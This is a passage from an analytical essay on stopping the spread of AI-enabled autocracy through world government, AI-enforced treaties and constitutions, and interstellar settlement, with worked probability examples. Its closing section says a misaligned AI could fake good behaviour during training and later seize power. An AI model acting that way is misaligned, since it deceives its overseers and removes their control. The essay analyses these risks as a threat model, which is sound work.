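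Even so, the leader's regime at the start is probably a useful guide to the risk of world autocracy. Suppose an autocratic leader had a 50% chance of going on to subjugate everyone else. Suppose also that a democratic leader had a 20% chance of falling to a coup while it held the lead, and that the new ruler would then have the same 50% chance of subjugating the world. The chance of world autocracy would be 50% with an autocracy in the lead and 10% with a democracy. The democratic leader would be as dangerous only if coups were much more likely or the people who staged them were more aggressive than established autocrats. For example, the two risks would be equal if the democracy had a 50% chance of falling to a coup and every successful plotter went on to conquer the world.

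A democracy with a decisive lead is less certain to bring about a good result, because it may stay free and do nothing. If the 80% of democracies that escaped a coup used their lead to achieve a reversal or a lasting freeze half the time, the chance of such a result would be 40%. The spread would continue in another 50% of cases, including coups whose leaders did not expand abroad.

Whether a democracy should seek the lead therefore depends on who, if anyone, would otherwise have it. On these invented numbers, if an autocracy would have it, a democratic lead cuts the risk that autocracy covers the world from 50% to 10%. If nobody would otherwise gain a decisive lead, the democracy accepts a 10% risk of world autocracy, perhaps within a few years, in exchange for a 40% chance of ending the spread. That could be a good bet for someone who expects the remaining open societies to fall within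 decades, but it looks much worse if they would otherwise last thousands of years.

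## One world government

A country with a decisive lead could force the rest of the world to obey it. Countries could also create a common authority by giving up the right to decide when to use force. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Assadi drops the territory from this definition, so that a world government holds the monopoly over all of human civilisation, including any settlements in space.

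Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the wider concept of a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist would each be a singleton. Even a moral code could be one, if it told its followers to favour each other and had so many followers that everyone else had to join. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

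A singleton could stop the spread of AI autocracy without looking like a government. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. If one of those rules forbade building an AI autocracy, countries could manage everything else themselves.

A world government might not stop the spread of AI autocracy. *Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) describes how loose such a government could be. Countries would have to stop seeing each other as physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and accept a common procedure for making binding decisions about force. They could keep their own economies, local politics and even armies, which the world state would call on much as NATO calls on its members' forces. If such a state kept the peace but ignored its members' politics, it would prevent conquests, but members could still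 fall one at a time to coups by their own strongmen.

### How a world government could form

Assadi describes two basic routes to world government, agreement and conquest, and expects any real case to mix them. Governments could agree to a union all at once, or international bodies could slowly gain power until they can enforce their decisions. National policies have already converged somewhat since the Cold War; for example, very different countries have similar rules on human cloning. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that national elites could merge into a global elite that gradually became a kind of world government.

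The push for union could also come from a movement that does not exist yet. An Islamic caliphate came to rule most of the Middle East and North Africa, but someone in AD 600 wondering whether a single state would ever rule the region would probably have considered only Persia and Byzantium, because Islam did not yet exist.

Conquest is possible without a sudden technological lead. Assadi points out that one group of countries could keep growing at an ordinary rate while its rivals stagnated. At 2% a year, it would be ten times as rich as an initially equal rival after about 116 years. Agreement may also end in some coercion, because it is much easier to imagine nearly every country joining a union voluntarily than all of them.

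There is historical evidence both for and against a world government forming. People have lived in ever larger political units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to cities, empires and superpowers, and a world government would be the next step. But no state has ever ruled the whole world. Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. Better surveillance would make central control easier, though wider use of cryptography could make it harder.

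Wendt is more confident, and guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years. He cites an estimate that the number of independent political communities fell from 600,000 in 1000 BC to about 200 today. That decline does not support so early a date. On average, the number halved about every 260 years, and at that rate it would take another 2,000 years to fall from 200 to one. In the twentieth century the number rose, as colonies became independent.

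Wendt relies less on this trend than on a theory of why it should continue. People and groups want others to recognise them as equals with rights, and will fight for this. Rivalry between states also makes weapons more destructive, until the damage from war becomes unbearable. States first accept each other's right to exist, then give up war, then defend one another, and finally submit to a common authority. Every arrangement before the last is unstable because a great power can still use violence without answering to anyone.

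Wendt's theory also predicts that a world empire would break up, because its subjects would resist a ruler who did not recognise them, and suppressing them would be expensive. If Wendt is right, a world autocracy could not last. But the prediction depends on repression being expensive, and AI could make it cheap, as Finnveden and colleagues calculated for surveillance. Wendt also borrows the philosopher Hegel's argument that a master gets no satisfaction from the respect of slaves, but many dictators seem to have been satisfied with it.

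Shannon (2005), in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects to treating a world state as inevitable. Wendt says that human choices matter along the way, but that every path leads to a world state. Shannon argues that this distracts from the more useful question of what conditions would make a world state possible. The objection is especially strong for autocracy, because even if some world state were inevitable, people's choices could decide whether it was a free one.

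### How little force international bodies have

Today's international bodies can offer or withhold rewards, but they generally cannot compel a state to do anything. Assadi's example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries develop civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are illegally pursuing nuclear weapons. A government willing to give up the help can continue its weapons program.

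The talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 illustrate how slowly states agree even to write rules. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. A group of seven countries wanted a draft treaty within a year, but a Peruvian diplomat who was due to chair part of the talks proposed 2028 instead.

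The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and could act only by consensus. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, says that an overwhelming majority wanted to negotiate a binding treaty. After talking all night, the parties settled for a plan to draft an instrument that may not be legally binding. The convention has not produced a new law on weapons in 30 years.

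JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from the United States and Russia. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) also reports that countries which have the technology were reluctant to accept binding rules. This is a serious obstacle to any union by agreement, because the states that would have to give up the most force are also the ones with the least to fear from keeping it. Even a binding treaty would have had no world police to enforce it. Still, states may act differently after a great shock than they do in ordinary diplomacy, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars.

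### One government, one hazard

If a world government controlled what kind of regime its members could have, free countries would no longer fall one by one. But because, in Bostrom's words, "all the eggs are in one basket," they could all fall together.

A separate state that goes bad still has neighbours. It may fall behind them, they may invade it, their ideas and inventions may reach its people, and some of its people can leave. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, also cites the Soviet bloc as a case where the example of freer countries helped bring down a system. A bad world government would have no such neighbours. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* makes the same point about emigration, and adds that voters, who already know too little about national politics, would know even less about a world government's.

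How much the loss of free neighbours matters depends on whether AI autocracy is permanent. If it is, free neighbours could not rescue the people living under it, though the neighbours themselves would still be free. If it can occasionally fall, removing every neighbour also removes some of the most likely causes of its fall.

Suppose a free world government has a 1% chance each year of being captured by an autocrat. The chance of capture within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the world instead consists of ten independent blocs with the same yearly risk, each has a 63% chance of capture within the century, but the chance that all ten are captured is 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%.

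The expected share of the world that is still free after a century is 37% in both cases. In this example, separation makes it very likely that some people are still free, though it does not make the average person any freer.

A union's greater exposure could be justified if the union were much harder to capture than an ordinary country. The table compares the ten blocs with a union that has the same yearly risk and with one that has a tenth of that risk.

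| Years | Chance that all ten blocs have fallen (1% a year each) | Chance that a union has fallen (1% a year) | Chance that a safer union has fallen (0.1% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 10% |
| 200 | 24% | 87% | 18% |
| 500 | 94% | 99% | 39% |

For about the first 180 years, the ten blocs are less likely than the safer union to leave no one free, but after that the union does better. The union's expected share of free people is higher from the beginning, and after a century it is 90%, compared with 37% for the blocs. The safer union is therefore the better choice for keeping as many people as possible free, while separate blocs are better for avoiding a world with no free people, at least for the first century or so. As before, the case for the blocs depends on their being independent.

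A union might be safer than a country because it would have no foreign enemies, so its leaders could not use a war to justify emergency powers or to rush obedient robots into the army. No foreign government could sponsor a coup either. But a successful plotter would gain control of the whole world. To keep its monopoly of force, the union would have to watch for secret armies and perhaps secret AI projects, and anyone who captured it would gain those surveillance powers. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which countries peacefully cede power to international institutions to manage global risks, and totalitarians later turn those institutions against them. It is therefore unclear whether a union would be safer than a country at all, let alone ten times safer.

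### Caplan's estimates

Bryan Caplan put numbers on the danger in a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. As he repeats in a post on Econlib (2008), an economics website, he gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. 80,000 Hours quotes the estimates he makes under particular conditions:

- If the number of independent countries does not decrease, the chance falls to 0.1%.
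- If the number falls to one, it rises to 25%.
- If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, it is 3% where parents are free to choose and 10% where governments regulate the screening extensively.

The estimates rest mainly on how totalitarian regimes have ended. In the extracts from the chapter in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan points to defeat in war and to successors who relaxed a dead leader's rule. To last, a regime therefore needs successors who will not relax its rule. But it must also keep up with freer rivals, which exposes its future leaders to foreign ideas that may weaken their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals, so it could shut those ideas out. Genetic screening presumably matters because a state that controlled it could select for obedience.

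The contrast between 0.1% and 25% is less informative than it looks. A world totalitarian government could hardly arise while the number of countries stayed the same, so the lower figure is small almost by definition. The higher figure covers every way the number could fall to one, including conquest by a totalitarian state. A union formed by agreement among democracies should be less dangerous than such a conquest. If a world totalitarian government always requires a single country, the 5% and the 25% together imply a one-in-five chance that the world will come under one government in the next thousand years.

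Caplan admits that the numbers involve guesswork, and he estimated them long before today's AI. They may also leave out some world autocracies. Forethought's Will MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that a future world dictator might not need totalitarian methods such as mass surveillance, because most of the population could be AI systems designed to support him.

80,000 Hours roughly estimates a 0.3% chance that someone establishes permanent rule in the next century. It multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes such rule possible, a 25% chance that someone tries to establish it and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. Caplan's 5% comes to about 0.5% per century if spread evenly over ten centuries. The two figures are close, but they measure somewhat different things and neither is based on much data, so their agreement only weakly supports either.

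Caplan also warns people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity that unification could be the greater threat. By his own numbers, whether it is depends on how large the other threats are and how much a union would reduce them. A union that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points might be worth a few extra points of risk of tyranny, but one that cut it by a tenth of a point would not be.

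### Who founds it, who votes and who can leave

A union's founders would choose its rules, including the voting system, which alone could decide who ran it. Based on the earlier figures for the balance between regimes, democracies would have a majority under some voting systems but not others.

| Basis for votes | Democracies' share |
|---|---|
| One vote per country | 49% |
| Population | 26%, or 44% if India counts as a democracy |
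| Economic output | 60–70%, on a looser definition of democracy |
| AI computing power added since 2022 | At least 72%, from the United States alone |

Democracies and AI autocracies would each favour a system that gave them control, and neither has much reason to join a union it expects the other to run. A union of all countries is therefore likely to be weak at first or to require every country's consent. Democracies could instead form a union without the autocracies and admit new members only once they are free, as the European Union does. That union would tend towards open government, but AI autocracies could keep absorbing countries outside it while it grew.

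Requiring consent stops the majority from oppressing a member, but it also stops the majority from acting against a member that is becoming an autocracy. The European Union can suspend a member's voting rights for a serious breach of its values only if all the other governments first agree that the breach has occurred. Two governments that are weakening their democracies can therefore protect each other.

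The right to leave would also help both free countries and autocrats. If an autocrat captured the union, free members could try to leave. If the union was free, a would-be autocrat could take his country out of it and do as he liked. A written right would mean little in either case if the central government had all the weapons. Wendt's version, in which members keep their own armies, gives them some means of enforcing the right but also makes civil war easier.

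Even an unreliable way to leave the union could be valuable. In the example of a union with a 1% yearly risk, suppose each of ten members had an independent 20% chance of breaking away when an autocrat took over. The chance that at least one escaped would be 89%. The chance that all ten lost their freedom together within the century would fall from 63% to about 7%, though any countries that escaped would have a very powerful enemy.

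Freedom of movement inside the union could partly serve the same purpose for individuals. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies. People could then compare them and move, as long as the central government stayed free. If an autocrat captured it, the variety would last only as long as the new ruler allowed.

### Constitutions that AI enforces

MacAskill explains how a dominant government could use AGI to preserve its constitution indefinitely. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. The AGI could then run the country directly. Alternatively, every military and police AI could obey the constitution, watch for attempts to build disloyal systems, and consult the constitutional AGI when the rules were unclear.

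Officials could guard against drift by reloading the original AGI to check its successors, much as *AGI and Lock-in* proposes. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the American constitution means.

Such a system could protect a free union against the kind of coup that worries Forethought, in which robots obey a leader who has broken the law, but it could preserve a dictator's constitution just as well. It would also preserve the founders' mistakes, unless the constitution required the AI to enforce fair procedures for amending it. An elected strongman could abolish elections if amendment were too easy, and the people would be subject to decisions they could no longer correct if it were too hard. Anyone who secretly altered the AGI before the union adopted it could control everything that followed.

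The founders would not need all of this on the first day. Lock-in escape velocity, in which each period of power secures a longer one, applies to a free constitution as much as to a dictator. MacAskill suggests that the point of no return could come well before permanent enforcement is possible. The framers of the American constitution had no AI, but they would have shaped the very long-run future if the United States reached superintelligence first and used AI to enforce institutions based on their ideas. Lock-in can also broaden over time, as when a world that has agreed on a few minimal moral rules gradually commits itself to many more.

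In the earlier example, rulers whose risk of losing power started at 10% and halved with each term had about an 81% chance of lasting forever. A union whose risk fell at the same rate would face roughly half its total risk in the first term, when its institutions were new and its AI least proven. A hurried founding, or one that left the choice of AI to a few people, could therefore do lasting damage.

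But if AI can protect a union's constitution this well, it can probably protect a country's too. If ten separate blocs each reduced their risk at the same pace, about eight of them would stay free forever, on average, and the chance of losing all ten would be negligible. So the best safeguard for a world government would also remove much of the reason to have one. Separate countries would still lack protection from each other, because a constitution that no citizen can overthrow does little to stop a foreign army.

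### Stopping the spread by treaty

Treaties might supply that protection without creating a single government for someone to capture, but states cannot easily bind themselves. Assadi notes that two companies can rely on a contract because a court will enforce it, while nobody can enforce a promise between sovereign states. A country that expects to be stronger in ten years may sincerely promise not to attack, but its rival knows the promise could be worthless by then.

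AI could replace the court. MacAskill thinks both sides might welcome the kind of AI-enforced treaty described earlier, since it would spare them a war or an arms race.

But they would have to verify each other's systems without giving away military secrets. The United States, for example, might like to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike, but the evidence could help an enemy find them. Assadi suggests that zero-knowledge proofs might eventually help. These are cryptographic methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They work well for mathematical statements about data, but they would not by themselves show that the data describe every robot a country owns, because a government could leave its secret factories out of the records.

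A promise not to invade would leave each country exposed to its own strongmen. To stop the spread, open societies would also have to promise to protect each other's constitutions. Each member's military AI could refuse orders from a leader who had cancelled an election, and the other members could inspect it regularly to check that it still would. Every country would keep its own forces and government, so a plotter who seized one country would not automatically control the others.

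The main weakness of this arrangement is that the members might all rely on the same AI. Suppose a treaty halved the yearly risk for each of ten blocs, from 1% to 0.5%, but a flaw in their shared system had a 0.1% chance each year of making them all fall at once. After a century, the expected share of blocs still free would rise from 37% to 55%, but the chance that all ten had fallen would also rise, from 1% to about 10%. Over 500 years the treaty would look better on both measures, with the chance that all ten had fallen at about 65% instead of 94%. Members could reduce the shared danger by using systems that different teams had built separately, although each member would then have more kinds of AI to inspect.

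Autocracies are unlikely to join such a guarantee, but they might still accept the promise of non-interference discussed earlier. Open societies could then have one agreement guaranteeing each other's freedom and a second, weaker one keeping peace with the autocracies. Together these would amount to a freeze, which would last as long as both sides' AI kept enforcing the peace and no country outside the agreements became strong enough to ignore them.

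## Rapid settlement of space

Distance might keep free and unfree states apart without the enforcement that a treaty needs. Light takes between three and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars but more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, and no ship, missile or message can go faster. If people or their machines settled many star systems, the regimes ruling them might be too far apart to conquer one another, and AI autocracy might stop spreading.

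The solar system is probably too small for settling it to halt the spread of AI autocracy. One power could still reach everyone in it, and the race to settle it might even produce a single ruler. It is more plausible that settling other star systems would halt the spread, but autocracies would keep everything they had claimed.

### What settlement would take

The best-known estimate comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). The paper considers only techniques that known physics allows, and assumes that people will eventually be able to automate any task and build machines that copy themselves.

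The settlers in the paper are machines. A probe would land on an asteroid, turn the rock into solar panels and factories, and build more probes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the part that lands would weigh 30 grams, including its AI. They point out that a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak that makes more acorns, and that a few grams of material as dense in data as DNA could hold the AI and all its blueprints. A much more cautious design from 1980 weighed 500 tons.

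To power the launches, the builders would take Mercury apart and turn about half of it into a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. They would start with one square kilometre of panels on the planet's surface. The panels would power machines that threw rock into space, and factories would turn the rock into more collectors, which would power more digging. Even if each batch took five years to process, Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of it removed in the last four.

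Magnetic guns or lasers could launch the probes, but each probe would have to carry its own fuel for stopping. The fuel it needs follows from the relativistic rocket equation

Δ*v* = *c* tanh(*w* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁))

where Δ*v* is the speed the probe has to lose, *c* is the speed of light, *m*₀ and *m*₁ are its masses before and after braking, and *w* measures how good the rocket is. For a fission rocket *w* is about 0.04, so stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light takes a rocket of about 31 tons. The table gives the paper's rounded designs, with enough probes to reach every accessible galaxy.

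| Braking rocket | Mass at launch | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time the swarm needs to power all the launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tons | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tons | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These times depend heavily on the 30-gram machine. With the 500-ton design, they range from about 940 to 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg are least sure about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust, which could destroy a fast probe. If there were ten times as many large dust particles as they assume, probes would struggle to get beyond the nearest group of galaxies.

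Other writers accept the general idea but not always the details. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, treats such probes as feasible but calls its own scenarios extremely speculative. The astronomer David Kipping finds the 2013 paper too complicated, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). He prefers a model with three main quantities (how often galaxies start sending probes, how fast the probes travel and when they begin), because guesses about advanced technology tend to become outdated.

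People could escape a regime on Earth without leaving the galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg think launching probes to every star in the Milky Way would take about as long as launching them to every reachable galaxy. There are more stars to target than galaxies, but the probes could travel more slowly.

MacAskill's Forethought essay draws on the 2013 paper to argue that settlement could start surprisingly soon after AI begins to speed up research. Each craft could carry an AGI, which would build an industrial base and a radio telescope to receive further instructions. The groups with the most power at that time might keep it indefinitely.

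But launching first secures territory only if nobody soon builds a much faster probe. A probe that left at half the speed of light for a star 100 light years away would take 200 years to get there. If a rival launched one at 99% of light speed ninety years later, the rival's probe would arrive nine years earlier.

### Who would control the solar system

Anyone launching probes on this scale would first need a large share of the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches Earth. In the Forethought essay on outgrowing the rest of the world, Davidson argues that a country could gain a decisive lead by capturing the energy that misses Earth. Its output might rise a billionfold if raw materials did not run short first. Once it held more than 99.9% of the solar system's resources, it could probably also take control of everything beyond the solar system.

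Davidson leaves open whether one country could seize so much. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if others realised what they stood to lose. But settlement could make a temporary lead permanent. If a country's technological lead let it produce 90% of world output, the others would catch up once it had nothing left to invent, unless it had already claimed 90% of the solar system.

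Armstrong and Sandberg's figures suggest that the outcome would depend mostly on who started first. On their assumptions, the swarm would grow about 2.7-fold a year once the first few batches were in place. Suppose two countries began with equal equipment, drew on the same supply of rock and did not interfere with each other. A one-year head start would give the earlier country 73% of the collectors by the time the rock ran out, and a five-year head start would give it 99%. If they started together with 60% and 40% of the equipment, they would finish with the same shares of the collectors. But if the smaller one started a year early, it would finish with 64%.

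Faster factories would make a head start even more valuable. If each batch took one year to process instead of five, the swarm would grow about 37-fold a year, and a one-year lead would give the leader a 97% share. Rivals could therefore avoid a winner-takes-all result if they watched each other closely and started together, but a country that hid its project for a year or two might not need to be the richest to win.

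Forethought's podcast has discussed other advantages of going first, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from mistakes, and the use of materials that don't have to be launched from Earth. Solar collectors close to the Sun could also shade those farther out.

A country that won this race could threaten everyone else in the solar system. In a 2026 talk about war in space, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours said that blowing Earth apart would take about 10³² joules. A complete swarm that captured a third of the Sun's output would collect that much in nine days, and destroying a city would take a tiny fraction of it.

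A more hopeful article in Nautilus, a science magazine, argues that war between worlds in the solar system would leave every side worse off. That is plausible while each side can badly hurt the other, but it would be much less plausible if one side had nearly all the energy.

Military writers disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage even in orbit around Earth. *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024) argues that better weapons, mobility and tracking favour the attacker. Inkstick, an online security magazine, argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the advantage to the defender. Neither argument is strong evidence about a solar system full of self-copying factories, but the disagreement is a reason not to assume that space always favours defence.

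Settling the solar system therefore looks more like another way to gain a decisive lead than a way to escape one. An autocrat who controlled the swarm could stop anyone from leaving for the stars, while a free country could let others leave and hope that distance kept them safe.

### Why star systems might be easy to hold

Conquest could be much harder between stars. MacAskill argues that if defence became permanently dominant there, even a weak regime could keep its star systems indefinitely, and the original division of star systems would change only through gifts and trades.

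The most detailed argument for this is in another essay by Millidge, *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*. Wiblin's talk explains it with an imaginary war between two neighbouring galaxies, 2.5 million light years apart. Each belongs to a civilisation that uses the energy of all its stars and has nothing left to invent.

The attacker could combine the power of its stars into a laser that would destroy a planet like Earth in about a thousandth of a second. The beam would arrive without warning. But the attacker would see its targets as they were 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to reach them. It could hit stars and planets, whose orbits are predictable, but not billions of habitats that kept changing course at random.

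Fast projectiles could steer towards their targets as they approached. However, one travelling at 90% of light speed would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch, giving the defender plenty of time to prepare. If applied early, a small push from a nearby laser would be enough to make it miss, and would take far less energy than the launch.

Invasion ships would be worse still, because they would have to stop. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), an invader cannot rely on equipment at its destination to slow it down, so it has to carry braking fuel and accelerate that fuel too. By the rocket equation above, a fission-powered ship would need to weigh about a million times as much as whatever it landed. Its exhaust would also reveal its position for thousands of years.

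Millidge, who is not a physicist, warns that some of the specifics could be wrong. One commenter in an online discussion of the same question thinks defence dominance is about 80% likely. A possible counterargument is that the most efficient structures for using a star's energy may be too large to dodge attacks, so defenders would have to use less efficient ones to stay safe.

The argument is also much weaker for neighbouring stars than for neighbouring galaxies. A projectile from the nearest star at 90% of light speed would give less than six months' warning, and at 99% only about 16 days. A probe that had just landed would also not yet have built lasers or sensor networks, so a rival that arrived a few years later with more equipment might easily destroy it. Wiblin similarly argues that humanity today would be an easy target because it lives on one planet with a predictable orbit.

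A conqueror might attack even if it needed far more resources than the defender. One writer on space governance guesses that an attacker would have to use about five times as much as the defender, and perhaps as much as twenty times. Suppose the ratio is five, and a defender puts the whole output of its star into a war that lasts a century. The attacker would use 500 years' worth of one star's output to win a star that could shine for billions of years. A regime that planned far enough ahead might think this worthwhile. Free systems would therefore need defences strong enough to make conquest fail, or they would have to defend one another across distances that took years to cross.

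### What distance would not stop

An attacker might avoid having to win a war by slipping a few self-copying machines into a rival's territory and letting them build an army there. Wiblin thinks a mature civilisation could find and destroy such intruders, but its monitoring would have to work almost perfectly, even during a bombardment. Such a surveillance system could also help a local ruler take over.

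Messages would cross the same distances at the speed of light, with no need to brake. A hostile message might carry a computer virus or persuasive propaganda. A colony that listened for instructions from home, as MacAskill's probes would, could check each message's cryptographic signature. This would keep out impostors, but not an autocrat who had captured the home government and its signing keys. Refusing all messages would be safer, but would cut the colony off from warnings and new ideas.

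The colony might also be unfree from the start. If an AI autocracy sent out probes carrying copies of the AI that enforced its rule, the autocracy would establish itself wherever the probes landed. Armstrong and Sandberg think distant colonies are less likely to drift from their founders' values if probes fly directly to their targets instead of hopping from star to star, because at most two rounds of settlement might then separate the original society from its most distant colony. A free society could use the same method to send out copies of a free constitution.

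Distance would not prevent coups at home either. In the earlier example, the last of ten free blocs falls after about 290 years on average. With a billion independent star systems, each facing the same 1% yearly risk, the last would fall after about 2,100 years. This is only about seven times as long, because half of the remaining free systems would fall every 69 years.

Free societies could last much longer if they founded new ones faster than the old ones fell. Suppose each founded another every fifty years on average and had a 1% chance of falling each year. The chance that a single free society and all its descendants would eventually fall would be one half, and for ten such societies it would be about one in a thousand. But this growth could continue only while there were unclaimed stars within reach. After that, free societies would need to reduce their own risk of falling, for example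 with AI-enforced constitutions.

### How the stars might be divided

If star systems are easy to hold, how people first divide them matters a great deal. MacAskill considers three ways to do this. If each system belongs to whoever reaches it first, the regimes with the best technology will get the most. An auction would favour the richest. Governments could instead agree on principles for a fair division, though they might choose bad ones and make their mistake permanent.

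One researcher's naive extrapolation gives a coalition of autocracies 20 to 25% of humanity's future, because autocracies now produce perhaps that share of the world's output and often cooperate. This assumes that the regimes do not reform and that nobody is both able and willing to dislodge them. The researcher separately suggests that there may be a more than 1% chance of a totalitarian or fanatical regime controlling a significant part of the future indefinitely.

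The estimate of autocracies' share of world output looks too low. Voronoi's figures imply 30 to 40%, and a stricter definition of democracy would raise that. But their share of output would be a good guide to their share of space only if wealth decided how space was divided. Autocracies have most of the world's people but little of its AI computing power, so they would get a much larger share if space were divided by population and might get a much smaller one in a race that depended on AI.

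If autocracies received 30% of the Milky Way's roughly 250 billion stars, they would have about 75 billion, and the people or digital minds living there could vastly outnumber everyone who has ever lived on Earth. Open societies would still fare far better under this division than if they were gradually absorbed, but it could remove the last hope of rescue for people already living under an AI autocracy.

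### Whether settlement would favour tyranny

Human settlements in space could be unusually easy to oppress. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has argued that tyranny is a particular danger where people depend on machines for air and water. A government that controls the oxygen supply can threaten everyone's life at once, and its opponents cannot easily leave. Settlers could reduce the danger by building many independent oxygen plants, but this would cost more, and they might accept central control after a serious accident.

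Space settlements might also restrict decisions that free societies on Earth can leave to individuals, because the group's survival could depend on them. *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* (Milligan, 2024) gives abortion as an example. If having children in space proved difficult, a small settlement might restrict abortion in order to survive, but a complete ban would risk more people than its life support could sustain.

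Milligan's essay mainly reviews *Dark Skies* (2020), in which the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people should give up most plans to expand into space for at least several centuries. Deudney fears that weapons in space would make nuclear war more likely, that states could turn asteroid-deflection technology against Earth, and that a Mars colony might start a devastating war with Earth. Building and running large projects in space could also push the world towards a single authoritarian state.

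If Deudney is right, settling the solar system could complete the spread of autocracy before anyone reached another star. Ian Crawford, who has written a reply to Deudney's book, proposes a federal world government to manage the dangers, but Deudney rejects this because he thinks it would also lead to authoritarian rule. Al Globus of the National Space Society thinks Deudney exaggerates the connection between settlement and nuclear missiles.

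Milligan takes the dangers seriously but doubts that anyone can predict where expansion will lead. The threat from asteroids, for instance, might be greatest for a limited period, because the technology for steering one towards Earth could also steer it away. Milligan also sees no realistic way to persuade governments to give up space. That objection is strong against a complete retreat from space, but much weaker against Deudney's proposal that no single government or company should be able to redirect asteroids.

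Cockell's argument applies less to the first journeys to the stars, because a 30-gram probe carries no passengers who need air. The rules its AI carries matter instead. An autocrat could not supervise a colony when every order took years to arrive, so he would have to trust its AI completely or forbid the journey. Holding elections across many light years would also be difficult, so in a democracy each system would probably have to govern itself.

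Some people hope that dissidents could escape to the stars, as religious minorities once crossed the Atlantic. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how an oppressed group might send a few very fast probes towards the edge of the reachable universe. Because the universe is expanding, pursuers who noticed too late could never catch them. But launching a single 35-ton fission probe at half the speed of light would take about a year and a half of the world's present energy use, so the group would need a share of the solar system's industry.

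The possibility of escape might also make a regime expand faster. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that the surest way to prevent escape is to get everywhere first. A dominant regime could send "police probes" to most of the universe, even if it had no other use for the territory, and the probes could sit idle indefinitely until someone arrived. An autocrat who controlled the Sun's energy could do this using little of it, so dissidents would need to leave before anyone gained such control.

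### The law and the plans at the end of 2026

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory on the Moon or any other celestial body, but it is much less clear about what companies may take. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, another essay by MacAskill, notes that nobody has settled which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty, and calls the American position very permissive. The United States and Luxembourg have laws that support companies' rights to materials they extract from asteroids. Any country can also leave the treaty on a year's notice, so it might do little to stop a government about to claim most of the solar system.

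Current space projects are far smaller than those in Armstrong and Sandberg's paper. NASA and China both plan bases on the Moon, and companies have raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids. Japan's Hayabusa2 mission brought back about 5 grams of asteroid material, and America's OSIRIS-REx brought back about 120 grams. SpaceX has made launches much cheaper, and Google is working on solar-powered AI satellites. But Voyager 1, the fastest craft now leaving the solar system, would need about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star.

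MacAskill thinks governments are neglecting rules for large-scale space settlement because they consider it extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. Such rules could take effect automatically, for example once AI greatly accelerated research or the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. A new law or treaty could forbid non-scientific journeys beyond the solar system without international agreement. Countries might accept this more readily now, while nobody can make such a journey, than they would when one country was about to make one.

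Waiting would give people more time to agree on a fair division, but could leave open societies with less to claim. If each free bloc had a 1% chance of falling every year, only about 60% of them, on average, would still be free after a fifty-year delay. If the chance were 1% per century, more than 99% would still be free. A long pause is much easier to justify if autocracy is spreading slowly, or if governments use the time to make their countries harder to capture.

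## Catastrophe from misaligned AI

A decisive lead, a world government or the settlement of space would still leave some human in charge. Misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, could take control from everyone. It could also cause a disaster that people survive and contain, after which ordinary politics would resume with new laws and fears.

Extinction or an AI takeover would end the spread of human autocracy, but neither would leave any open societies. After a takeover, a misaligned AI might let people live comfortably and even let a town elect its mayor, but the town would not be an open society, because its voters could not remove the AI. After a contained disaster, the same kinds of states would still exist, and open societies would still risk being absorbed.

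According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI systems whose goals conflicted with people's might prefer a world they controlled, and clever ones could fake good behaviour during training and seize power later. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Some of the experts it surveys find this implausible and others find it likely.

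### Who controls the future after a takeover

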